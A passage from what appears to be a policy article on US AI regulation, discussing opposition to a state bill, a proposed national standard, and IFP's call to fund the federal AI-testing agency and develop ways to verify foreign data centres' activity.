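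Neither argument explains opposition to measures that would barely slow AI development. Fiefia's bill would hardly have helped China catch up. The White House might still have opposed it because it wanted one national standard, and it proposed a "minimally burdensome" one in March. A government that wants the option of slowing down later could also prepare for it cheaply. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for the federal agency that tests AI models, which is about 0.15 percent of the extra tax revenue the industry itself estimates. It also asks for a programme to develop ways of verifying what other countries' data centres are doing.
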